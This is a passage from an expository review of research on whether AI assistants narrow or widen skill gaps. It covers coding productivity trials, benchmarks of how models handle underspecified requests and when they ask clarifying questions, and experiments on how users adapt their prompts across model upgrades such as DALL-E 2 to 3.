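Unlike nearly all the studies above, METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares a better model with a worse one. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a language model, and the researchers randomly gave each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This 1.8-times speed-up is an average, so it doesn't show whether stronger researchers gained more.

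### Why the coding studies disagree

In the Copilot trials in the last section, juniors gained more, but Daniotti and colleagues found the reverse. A trial at Google is closer to the second result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI. But hours of coding are not the same as seniority, and the studies differ in other ways too.

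| Study | Tool and period | Measure | Random assignment | Result by experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Demirer's team | Copilot, to 2023 | Completed tasks | Yes, at two of three firms | Juniors gained more |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Any AI, to 2024 | Commits | No | Seniors gained more |
| Paradis and colleagues | Three AI features at Google, 2024 | Time on one set task | Yes | People who code more were faster with AI |
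| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | Time on the developers' own tasks | Yes, task by task | Experienced developers only; 19% slower |

The tool affects how much checking a user must do. A developer could judge one of early Copilot's short suggestions at a glance. Cursor's agent could edit files throughout a project, and the projects in METR's first trial averaged more than a million lines of code. Experienced users can contribute more to checking such edits, but doing so also takes up their time.

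Results also go out of date quickly. Ten developers took part in both METR trials, and their estimated result went from a slowdown to a speed-up within a year, although the tasks, pay and selection also changed.

The results also depend on how output is measured. Developers can make more commits by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, as Becker and colleagues point out, and a count of completed tasks has a similar weakness. Using data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that AI raised coding productivity but that the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output. With AI agents, the delay came from code review, in which developers check one another's changes, because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports a similar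 pattern, with a large increase in code but a smaller one in new software. Reviewers are often senior, so a junior who produces more code with AI may be using up a senior's time, which a count of each person's own output misses.

The Copilot trials, which assigned access at random, differ from Daniotti and colleagues' study in what they measured as well as in the quality of their evidence. The trials measured the effect of having access, so juniors' wider use of the tool added to their gain. Daniotti and colleagues estimated the gain associated with a given amount of use. This difference could explain some of the disagreement but not all of it, because they found no significant gain among early-career developers.

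### Judgment, difficult tasks and open goals

One explanation comes from the review in *Verified, not generated*, which linked a widening gap to users having to decide for themselves what to accept. It calls the expertise this requires the "judgement burden". In Kenya, the business owners had to supply that expertise. Where someone else supplies it, weaker users should gain most.

*Verified, not generated* tests the idea in a first-year economics course at a British university. In one half of the course, students got AI-generated podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions, all checked and corrected by a teaching assistant. The other half had none of these materials, and neither half had them the year before. Marks in the half with the materials rose by 2.34 out of 50 relative to the other half, and about three quarters of the gain came from the lowest fifth of marks. This fits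 the explanation but doesn't prove it, because no group received unchecked AI materials and weak students might have gained as much from any extra help.

Several studies that found a narrower gap also let users decide what to accept. Support staff could ignore any suggestion, and the professional writers could reject ChatGPT's draft. Weaker users did well in these studies because they could accept nearly everything and still get good results. It matters much less who judges the output when little of it is bad.

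That suggests a second explanation, that AI helps weaker users on tasks within the model's ability and stronger users on tasks beyond it. The IG experiment doesn't fit this view well. Using the same tools to write the same article, marketers matched the analysts, but technologists scored half a point lower, so what AI could do depended partly on who was using it. The Kenyan trial is also hard to classify as within or beyond the model's ability, since the AI adviser gave good and bad suggestions in the same answer. Otis and colleagues argue that this mix set their trial apart from earlier ones, where the AI's output was mostly useful or mostly harmful. If so, a more capable model that made fewer bad suggestions would help weak owners most, but the trial used a 2023 model and doesn't show whether this is true.

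Stronger users may also gain more when the goal is open. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an account of the Kenyan trial by the team that ran it, says that owners need help deciding "what problem to tackle", whereas earlier studies set narrow tasks. But Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveling Up or Leveling Down?*, found the opposite in business school exams with ill-defined questions, where weak students improved with AI and strong ones declined. These exams are also evidence against the judgement burden as an explanation, because the students had to assess the output themselves and the stronger ones did worse as a result. Time pressure may have kept them from using their judgement.

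The gap also narrowed on an open-ended business problem in the Argentine experiment, but a boss had chosen the questions and a report contained the facts. Nobody had to carry out the proposals, so a plausible bad idea could earn good marks from a grader, even though a shop owner who acted on it would lose money.

Given these exceptions, stronger users tend to gain more when the output mixes good and bad suggestions, weaker users lack the knowledge to tell them apart, and the result depends on doing so. Better intent inference could change the first condition by making fewer of the suggestions bad. The Kenyan AI adviser had no information about a business beyond what its owner typed, so much of its advice was generic. MIT Sloan Management Review suggests giving such tools more information about the user's circumstances, including through structured questions at the start. A weaker owner may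 not know whether discounts are a good idea, but can say what the goods cost, what they sell for and whether customers complain about the price. An assistant that asked for these facts could leave out discounts when they were a bad idea, so the owner would have one less bad suggestion to recognise.

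## How well do assistants work out what an underspecified request means?

An adviser that knew more about each Kenyan shop might have left out the discounts. To do that, an assistant has to fill the gaps in what its user tells it, and in 2026 researchers ran many tests of how well current models do this. Most tests delete part of a complete request and measure how much worse the result gets. The best models compensate for some of the missing information, but users who supply it still get much better results.

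### Defaults, context and questions

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the shop's logs show that most timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so retrying them would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't noticed this.

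The agent could avoid the double charge by default, if it learned in training that good payment code never charges an order twice. It could use its context, meaning whatever it can see besides the request, and check the logs to find out whether timed-out payments go through. Or it could ask the owner, who probably wouldn't know.

Defaults fail people who want something unusual. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and compared agents' answers with and without them. When a question about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation no longer mentioned the operation, the agent wrote largely about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 out of 1. Across their tests, the cited documents supported the agents' claims about as often as before, so a reader who checked the citations would have found about as many errors as usual, even though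 the answer had drifted to a different question. Some products also expand short prompts automatically, which adds more defaults of this kind.

An assistant's context includes files, the conversation so far and, in many products, a stored memory of facts about the user. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions between people and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the task needed. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agents could have found 52% by reading the project more carefully, but the users had to supply the rest.

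### When a question is worth asking

Asking is worthwhile when the benefit of the answer outweighs the interruption, as with the bookkeeping question about early-payment discounts. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) give an example of a harmful wrong guess. A customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The chatbot immediately pays from the current account, which empties it and triggers overdraft fees. The customer wanted the payment scheduled for the end of the month, by credit card.

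Suppose the customer gains 10 if the chatbot reads the request correctly and loses 40 if it doesn't, and the chatbot is 90% sure that the customer means "now". Paying at once yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average. Asking yields 10, minus perhaps 1 for the interruption, so the chatbot should ask even though it is probably right. In general, it should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that its best guess is wrong, *L* is how much worse a wrong guess is than a right one, and *c* is the loss from the interruption. Here *p* × *L* is 0.1 × 50 = 5 and *c* is 1, so the chatbot should ask unless it is more than 98% sure.

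If the customer wants a draft letter to the landlord instead, the harm from a wrong guess about the tone might be 2. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is less than 1, so the chatbot should write the letter without asking, even though it is unsure about the tone.

The calculation assumes that the customer's reply is correct. If replies are right only 85% of the time and the chatbot follows them, it averages 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5, minus the penalty for asking, which is worse than guessing. Asking beats guessing only if replies are right more than 92% of the time. Nearly everyone knows how they pay their rent, but a newcomer to bookkeeping may well give a wrong answer about credit notes. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore trains coding agents to ask questions that are likely to improve the result and that typical users can answer. Questions may also prompt users to think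 harder about what they want, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

### Training models to ask

Models don't follow this rule without training. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested a small language model on questions about company accounts. In one, the user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses it can set against future tax), but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. The untrained model asks for "more context", the user repeats the question, and the model gives a wrong figure that mixes the years. After training with the researchers' method, CIGAsk, the model asks which period the user means and answers correctly.

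CIGAsk rewards a model for a correct final answer and adds two further rewards. One of them, counterfactual information gain, measures how useful a question was. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio. If the reply raises the probability from 50% to 90%, the reward before weighting is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero. The copy has to stay frozen because a model that scored its own questions would change the scale as it learned. When Li, Wu and Meng let the model score its own questions, the final score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

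The asymmetric bonus depends on whether the model asks a clarifying question. On an ambiguous request, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for answering directly. Only 16% of the accounting questions are ambiguous, so if a direct answer to a clear question also earned 0.3, a model that never asked would earn the bonus on most questions.

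The table compares versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,952 accounting questions. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words in the final answer overlap with those in the correct one.

| Version of the model | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained, always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
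| Untrained, chooses for itself | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Information gain, no bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Bonus, no information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Forcing the untrained model to ask a clarifying question made it do worse than when it answered directly, because its questions were generic. The bonus taught the model to ask far more often, and information gain made the answers that followed its questions more accurate. But the trained model also asked for clarification on 26% of clear questions, which are much more common than ambiguous ones. If 16% of the test questions are ambiguous, about six in ten of its clarifying questions went to users whose request was already clear.

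Pranav M R and colleagues used a simpler reward, the share of omitted details the assistant recovers. They started from long descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details in each, and had a language model write a short request from what remained. A second model played the user. It had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, then wrote a description for an image generator.

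When allowed one question per hidden detail, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the details and the untrained one 28%. When neither could ask questions, the trained assistant recovered 14% and the untrained one 15%, so training had improved the assistant's questions but not its guesses. Training also did not teach the assistants when to stop asking. When they could choose, they generally stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average.

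Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the assistant on 76 people, who each tried to reproduce photographs by writing a prompt and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, people answered 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9 and took about 440 seconds instead of 534. Their images also ended up slightly closer to the target. Similarity rose by 0.016 from the first prompt with the trained assistant and by 0.009 with the untrained one, on a scale where identical images score 1. The trained assistant's questions and people's answers to them were longer, so people read and wrote more words in total.

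Both methods learned from simulated users who always knew the answer, and the people in the experiment could look at the photograph whenever they wanted. Neither test shows how much a trained assistant helps someone who doesn't know what a good result looks like.

### Not noticing, not asking and not using the evidence

When a model answers a vague request without comment, it may have missed the ambiguity or noticed it and gone ahead anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, separated these cases by asking models directly whether questions were ambiguous. The models often recognised the ambiguous ones, but when given the same kind of question to answer, they overwhelmingly answered it rather than asking for clarification. Supplying relevant documents made them even less likely to ask.

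The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested usually showed no sign of noticing when a question left out information they needed. On the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the question set, and gave no hint of a gap in 55% to 74%. Two agents built specifically for research asked in at most 2% of runs. Scores on the vaguest questions were 26% to 65% lower than on the complete versions. Scores usually fell further when agents stated an assumption and carried on than when they showed no awareness of a gap, perhaps because agents noticed only the worst gaps.

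How often an assistant asks clarifying questions depends on the model and the software around it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on three models, all since superseded, that each worked through 100 vague office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its work, and Claude asked its first halfway through. In *LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with information removed, GPT-5.2 asked needlessly in 38% of the runs in which it asked a question, while the Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little.

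Coding agents more often fail to use evidence available to them. Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a set of 40 coding and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that an agent can discover from the project, but the vague version of the request covers at most two. A language model plays a user who doesn't know the other requirements. The researchers gave each agent the vague request twice, once with standing instructions to do only what the request states and once with instructions to treat it as evidence and investigate. They also tested a complete request. The table gives the share of requirements that four of the models met on the first attempt.

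| Model | Vague request, taken literally | Vague request, investigated | Complete request | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% | 59% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5% | 69.4% | 94.1% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9% | 48.8% | 88.8% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 41.6% | 84.1% | 27% |

This is close to a direct test of how better inference affects people who write vague requests. Assuming a literal agent would do as well as Kimi K3 on a complete request, Kimi K3's ability to infer requirements cuts the gap between a vague user and a precise one from 57 points to 23. The vague user goes from missing about eight times as many requirements as the precise user to missing four times as many. But a payment module that meets four requirements out of five may still charge people twice. The eight strongest models met all five requirements 53 to 67 points less often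 with the vague request than with the complete one.

Liu and colleagues read 100 failed runs. In 72, the agent mishandled evidence about what the task required. In 25 of these, it followed its own rule instead of the project's documented one, and in 21, its own test showed the error but the agent never fixed it. In ten, it built what the user mistakenly believed was needed, although the records contradicted the user. Agents did worse on research tasks than on coding tasks because faulty code tends to fail when the agent runs it, whereas a study with a missing control group runs without an error.

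After a failed attempt, the simulated user reported the consequence, such as an order charged twice, and the agent tried again. The eight strongest models fixed 45% of the reported problems on the next attempt and another 15% on the one after that. They left 40% unfixed after both attempts, although they met 84% of those same requirements when the request stated the rule. An expert can give the agent the rule by writing "charge each order once, however many times it retries", while a novice can usually report only that a customer has complained.

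Agents do worst when a request leaves out a restriction. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions for a folder. With complete instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Success fell to 12.5% when the request omitted the goal and to 19.4% when it omitted details of the files or tools to use. When it omitted a restriction, such as which private data the agent must not open, agents finished the work as often as with complete instructions but broke a rule every time they did. Some of those rules were probably impossible to guess, so the zero success rate overstates how badly agents infer restrictions. But agents also seldom asked about them. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every agent that asked a question had then done as well as with complete instructions, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%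 for missing goals but only from zero to 3.2% for missing restrictions.

### How literal developers want models to be

Developers can choose how far a model goes beyond the words of a request. In Liu and colleagues' tests, standing instructions to be literal lowered the strongest models' scores by 16 to 34 percentage points. OpenAI sets out its choice in the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's introduction to an earlier version, explains that models give priority to OpenAI's rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Most of the guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, the company does not want models to pursue the good of humanity independently of this order. It says that if models chose which instructions to obey, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very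 broad level".

The October 2026 revision makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Under it, instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, and models should use judgment where instructions run out. Liu and colleagues also hold that instructions are strong evidence of what a person wants, but not the only evidence. The effect on the skill gap depends a lot on the defaults. The bookkeeper can override a default that doesn't suit her firm, but the newcomer can't object to one he doesn't know exists.

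A model that is better at following complete instructions isn't necessarily better at interpreting incomplete ones. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when instructions were complete. Averaged over the incomplete versions, they came fourth and fifth, with 17.0% and 13.6%, behind DeepSeek V4 Flash at 24.8%. The GPT-5.6 models also met the fewest requirements among the eight strongest models on Liu and colleagues' vague requests. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, but a firm that upgrades to a model with better scores on fully specified tasks could still get worse results for users who write the vaguest requests.

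### Whose requests agents handle best

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of user on 74 web browser tasks, such as planning a trip or sending a job offer. GPT-5.6 requested each task in the voice of four characters: an expert in the field, a retired person, a young adult and a busy professional with a deadline. The agent saw only what the character said. Nine models attempted every task, and the table gives their average results.

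| Who made the request | Share of the task completed | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark instruction | 68.9% | 4.04 |
| Expert | 50.4% | 3.59 |
| Busy professional | 44.5% | 3.33 |
| Young adult | 41.4% | 3.42 |
| Retired person | 40.2% | 3.10 |

The expert did best with every model. Their lead over the retired person was 11 percentage points with MiniMax M3, the oldest of the nine models, and 13 with the much newer GPT-6 Astra, so newer models had not obviously narrowed the absolute gap. The true lead may be larger, because a fifth of the expert's losses came from asking the agent to stop for a review before the final step, which the automatic check counted as failure.

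Retired characters left more unsaid. Requirements they never mentioned accounted for 23% of the cases where their requests did worse than the originals, compared with 6% for experts. But inference was not the main problem for any group. In 60% of all such cases, the agent worked on what the character asked for and got it wrong.

Telling the agent about the user didn't help. When Li, Cao and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra each character's profile, it wrote longer answers for experts and shorter ones for retired people, whose completion rate on information tasks fell by 7 percentage points. When the agent had to ask a question first, overall completion on the characters' requests was about the same, at 42% compared with 43%. In the main experiment, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out.

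These users are simulations, and the characters may exaggerate how retired people differ from professionals. Li, Cao and colleagues also cite a comparison with 451 real people, in which simulated users gave more complete information at the start, so real requests may leave out more, from experts as well as novices. CIGAsk learns from human annotators what counts as ambiguous, and Li, Wu and Meng warn that training a model this way may make it treat people unevenly if they phrase things differently. They tested CIGAsk only in English.

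Some omissions also harm answers more than others. Wen and colleagues found that leaving out a preference, such as the format of the answer, usually did little harm, while replacing technical terms with everyday words lowered scores significantly for most agents and sets of questions. When a question about how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans* mentioned only "a fungus", the agent wrote about other fungi too, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Users at any skill level can forget to mention a format, but newcomers may also not know the technical terms.

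## When a model improves, does the user's prompting matter less?

The tests in the last section gave every model the same requests. In ordinary use, people write different prompts for a better model, so part of the gain from an upgrade may depend on how they change their prompts. In *As Generative Models Improve, We Must Adapt Our Prompts*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured that part by giving people an older or a newer version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and asking them to reproduce a picture. The journal version, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, adds a second experiment and a mathematical model of who should gain from an upgrade.

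### Capacity, skill and effort

In the mathematical model, the quality of a result, *Q*, runs from 0 to 1. It depends on the AI's capacity to turn prompts into good results (*θ*), the user's skill at prompting (*s*) and the effort the user spends on writing and refining prompts (*x*):

*Q* = 1 − exp(−*θsx*)

More effort always improves the result, but each unit adds less than the one before. Each unit also costs the user *k*, so a sensible user stops when another unit would add less quality than it costs. This gives

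best effort = ln(*θs*/*k*) / (*θs*)

best quality = 1 − *k*/(*θs*)

where "best quality" means the quality the user gets by putting in the best effort. If *θs* is no greater than *k*, prompting isn't worth the trouble at all.

Suppose each unit of effort lowers a user's payoff by 0.05, a novice has a skill of 0.25 and an expert has a skill of 1. An upgrade then raises the AI's capacity from 0.4 to 0.8.

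| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Effort with the old model | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Quality with the old model | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Quality with the new model, same effort as before | 0.75 | 0.984 |
| Effort with the new model | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Quality with the new model | 0.75 | 0.9375 |

Doubling *θ* halves the absolute gap, from 0.375 to 0.1875. But it also halves each user's shortfall from perfect quality, which is *k*/(*θs*), so the novice's shortfall stays four times the expert's however good the AI becomes. The bookkeeper and the newcomer in the first section showed the same pattern.

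The table also separates the model effect from the prompting effect. The novice's best level of effort happens to be the same with both models, so the whole gain of 0.25 is a model effect. The expert would gain 0.109 with the same effort as before, but less effort is now enough, and putting in less reduces the gain by 0.047. Experts therefore get part of the benefit as saved work, which a comparison of quality alone leaves out. If we subtract the penalty for effort from each user's quality, the gap shrinks only from 0.46 to 0.36.

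Jahani and colleagues propose that upgrading a model brings users' results closer together overall. In their account, the model effect narrows the gap because people with poor results have more room to improve. The prompting effect widens it, but not enough to reverse the narrowing.

The claim about the prompting effect fails in the example. If both users had kept their old effort, the gap would have been 0.234, so adjusting their effort narrowed it to 0.1875. The claim does hold when the cost of effort is very low, as Jahani and colleagues assume. With a cost of 0.005, unchanged effort would shrink the gap from 0.0375 to about 0.002, and adjusted effort would bring it back up to about 0.019. But adjusting widens the gap here because both users cut their effort and the novice loses more quality by doing so, not because skilled users get more out of the new model's abilities.

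In the formula, a better AI makes more effort worthwhile only while *θs*/*k* is below *e* (about 2.72), or best quality is below about 0.63. Above that, a better AI should lead people to put in less effort. If people hardly mind the effort, almost everyone is above that point, yet participants wrote prompts that were 24% longer with the newer version of DALL-E. Length is an imperfect measure of effort, and a cash bonus gave people a reason to keep working on results that were already good. Still, the mismatch matters for the skill gap because, in this formula, whenever an upgrade leads both users to put in more effort, the weaker one gains more from the extra effort. The formula therefore can't produce both longer prompts and a prompting effect that favours skilled users.

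The prediction also depends on the choice of formula. In an alternative version where quality has no upper limit and capacity and skill are added instead of multiplied, both the model effect and the prompting effect narrow the gap.

### If inference raised the user's skill

Doubling *θ* makes every user's prompts twice as effective. Better intent inference might instead raise *s*, by making a poorly specified request work as if a more skilled person had written it. The numbers below illustrate the difference and don't come from an experiment.

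If inference provides half of the skill a user lacks, the novice goes from 0.25 to 0.625 and the expert stays at 1.

| | Novice's quality | Expert's quality | Absolute gap | Ratio of shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 4 to 1 |
| Capacity doubles | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.1875 | 4 to 1 |
| Inference supplies half the missing skill | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.075 | 1.6 to 1 |

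Under this assumption, better inference narrows the gap by either measure, and the expert gains nothing from it. The result reverses if inference works best on requests that are already fairly good. Suppose inference raises the same novice's skill by 25% but doubles that of a competent user who starts at 0.5. The novice's quality rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and the competent user's from 0.75 to 0.875, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.275. Yang and colleagues found that models guess formatting far better than conditional requirements, which suggests that the gap could widen this way, since the details newcomers omit are the harder ones to guess.

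### Copying a picture, designing a logo

In their first experiment, in December 2023, Jahani and colleagues analysed the work of 1,893 people they had recruited online. Each person tried to reproduce one of 15 pictures, which included graphic designs and photographs of buildings. The researchers randomly assigned them DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a feature that rewrote their prompts, and participants did not know which they had. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the generator kept no memory of earlier prompts. Everyone earned $4, and those whose best image was in the top fifth earned another $8. Software scored how closely each image resembled the original. Because the same prompt can produce different images, the researchers generated ten for every prompt and averaged the scores.

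Images from DALL-E 3 were closer to the original than images from DALL-E 2 by 0.0164, or about 0.19 standard deviations. DALL-E 3 users also wrote about seven more words per prompt, and the difference grew with each attempt. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words probably described more of the picture.

To split the gain between model and prompting, Jahani and colleagues ran prompts written for each model through the other. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2, a model effect that makes up 51% of the total gain. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored a further 0.0079 higher on that model, a prompting effect of 48%. (The researchers estimated each figure separately, so they don't add up exactly.) On DALL-E 2, prompts written for DALL-E 3 did no better than those written for DALL-E 2. The extra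 detail helped only with a model that could use it, whereas in the formula more effort helps with any model.

The second experiment, in mid-2025, used the same set-up but asked 1,857 participants to design logos. One brief asked for a logo for a family-owned brewery in Vermont that showed a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no right answer to compare with, so a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged nearly 21 million pairs of logos, and the researchers converted its choices into a strength score for each logo. DALL-E 3 raised the average score by 0.81, and a logo with that much more strength than another would win about 69% of the time. People again wrote prompts about 25% longer for DALL-E 3, but 93% of the gain came from the model. The other 7% was the effect of prompting, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

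The results differ because the tasks required users to communicate different things. A person copying a picture knew exactly what they wanted, and the generator could learn it only from the prompt. The judge would accept any attractive logo with a pine tree, hops and barley, so good defaults were enough. A real brewer would have preferences that the brief left out, and a judge who shared them might have rewarded detailed prompts more. The scores are also uncertain, because raters often disagreed with each other when Jahani and colleagues asked them to compare about 19,000 pairs as a check.

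### Rewriting people's prompts

In OpenAI's standard version of DALL-E 3, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt, usually by adding detail. This is a crude form of intent inference, since GPT-4 filled gaps in the request without asking. Participants who had the feature didn't know about it.

In the copying task, GPT-4's rewriting of prompts cut the gain from DALL-E 3 by 58%, from 0.0164 to 0.0069. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 and run unchanged on DALL-E 3 gained more, at 0.0084. GPT-4 couldn't see the picture the user was copying, so any detail it added was a guess. The true loss may be larger, because Jahani and colleagues couldn't switch rewriting off completely for the comparison group. Hidden rewriting also makes it harder for users to learn from mistakes, because the image they see reflects words they didn't write.

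For logos, rewriting raised the gain by 3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Extra detail did no harm when there was no specific picture for it to contradict.

### Whose results improved?

Jahani and colleagues also estimated the gain at different points in the distribution of results. The table gives the gains their estimates imply at the tenth and ninetieth percentiles.

| | Copying, near the bottom | Copying, near the top | Logos, near the bottom | Logos, near the top |
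|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 0.021 | 0.012 | 1.07 | 0.55 |
| Model effect | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Prompting effect | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

In both experiments, the weakest results improved almost twice as much as the strongest, so the spread narrowed. Jahani and colleagues attribute this to the model effect, because only that effect varied reliably with the quality of the result. But in the copying task, the estimated prompting effect declined nearly as steeply from the weakest results to the strongest, though that estimate is noisier and the decline could be due to chance. There is no sign in either experiment that prompt adaptation helped the best results most.

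These are percentiles of results, not of people's skill. Each participant used only one version of DALL-E, so the comparison is between the weakest results of two different groups. In MIT Sloan's *Study*, an article about the copying experiment, Jahani says people who "start off at the lower end" of the performance scale benefited most. This is true only if people would have ranked in much the same order with either model.

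*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) measured skill beforehand by having translators do a task without AI. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model cut the time slower translators needed by 21.1%, compared with 4.9% for faster ones. If a slow translator took 60 minutes and a fast one 40, the gap would fall from 20 minutes to about 9. Better models therefore also narrowed the gap by initial skill, at least with the models of that time. But a translator starts with a finished text, so there is little to specify. The result shows that better models can help weaker workers most, but not how they change the value of good instructions.

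The DALL-E experiments cover one upgrade of one type of AI, and participants had less than half an hour to learn to use it. The lack of memory is probably the largest difference from today's assistants. In a conversation, a user who leaves something out can correct the result in the next message, which should make a good first prompt less important, but only for users who can see what is wrong.

### Replaying prompts on text and code

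Tests with text and code in 2026 mostly used prepared prompts on several models, without recruiting new users. They show how well a given instruction keeps its value from one model to another.

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested prompting techniques on older and newer versions of three model families. They used 195 Python function-writing tasks to compare plain prompts with versions that added, for instance, two examples of the function's inputs and outputs or an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the number of functions that passed their tests, averaged over three runs.

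| Model | Plain prompt | Change with two examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 |

Examples helped the newer GPT model less than the older one. They remained useful for Mistral and went from harmful to slightly helpful for Qwen. Telling the model to reason step by step helped Mistral 7B but slightly hurt Mistral Large, perhaps because newer models already do this without being told. The differences amount to a few functions, and all six models are now old. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o did hardly any better than GPT-3.5, so there was almost no model improvement to compare with the effects of prompting.

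More recent models give a clearer sign of decline. *EMO* (2026) reports how much three generations of Qwen models gained when software rewrote their prompts in response to feedback. Rewriting alone added about 6.9 points on Qwen2.5, 7.7 on Qwen3 and 1.7 on Qwen3.5. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes replacing Claude 3 Haiku with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite in a question-answering system. The developers tried to adapt the prompt they had tuned for Haiku, both by hand and automatically, but no adapted prompt was clearly better than the original. Some automatic versions made fewer mistakes on the developers' own test only because the model declined to answer more often, and they did worse on a second set of questions.

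Unlike these tests, which changed a prompt's wording or arrangement, *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) changed its content. It studied "skills", files of instructions that coding agents load for a particular kind of task. When a revised file added a rule, all 16 models tested followed that rule much more often, by 36 to 54 percentage points on one set of files. Adding only the line that stated the rule gave about two thirds of the full gain, while unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect. Better models still needed the written rules because they had no other way to know them.

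So knowing how to phrase a prompt seems to matter less as models improve, at least in some model families, while supplying a missing fact still matters. The copying experiment fits this account, since its longer prompts told DALL-E 3 more about the picture. Users will lose the advantage they get from knowing tricks, but not the one they get from knowing a project's rules. The bookkeeper's advantage over the newcomer is mostly knowledge like those rules, though the next section covers the direct evidence on which skills still help.

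### New models and old habits

People in the DALL-E experiments were using their model for the first time and had money at stake, whereas everyday users bring habits from earlier models. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Bing Copilot and with WildChat, a free public chatbot, found that individual users changed their behaviour little over time, and that the population's habits changed mainly because new users arrived with different ones. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and found signs that the new model led them to experiment again. If both are right, an upgrade may be one of the few times people reconsider how they prompt, and those who don't may miss some of its benefits.

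Prompts don't always get longer as models improve. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more indirect and fragmentary, and left more of the request implied. People may have learned that they can rely on the assistant to work out the rest, but the two samples come from different users, who may have wanted different things.

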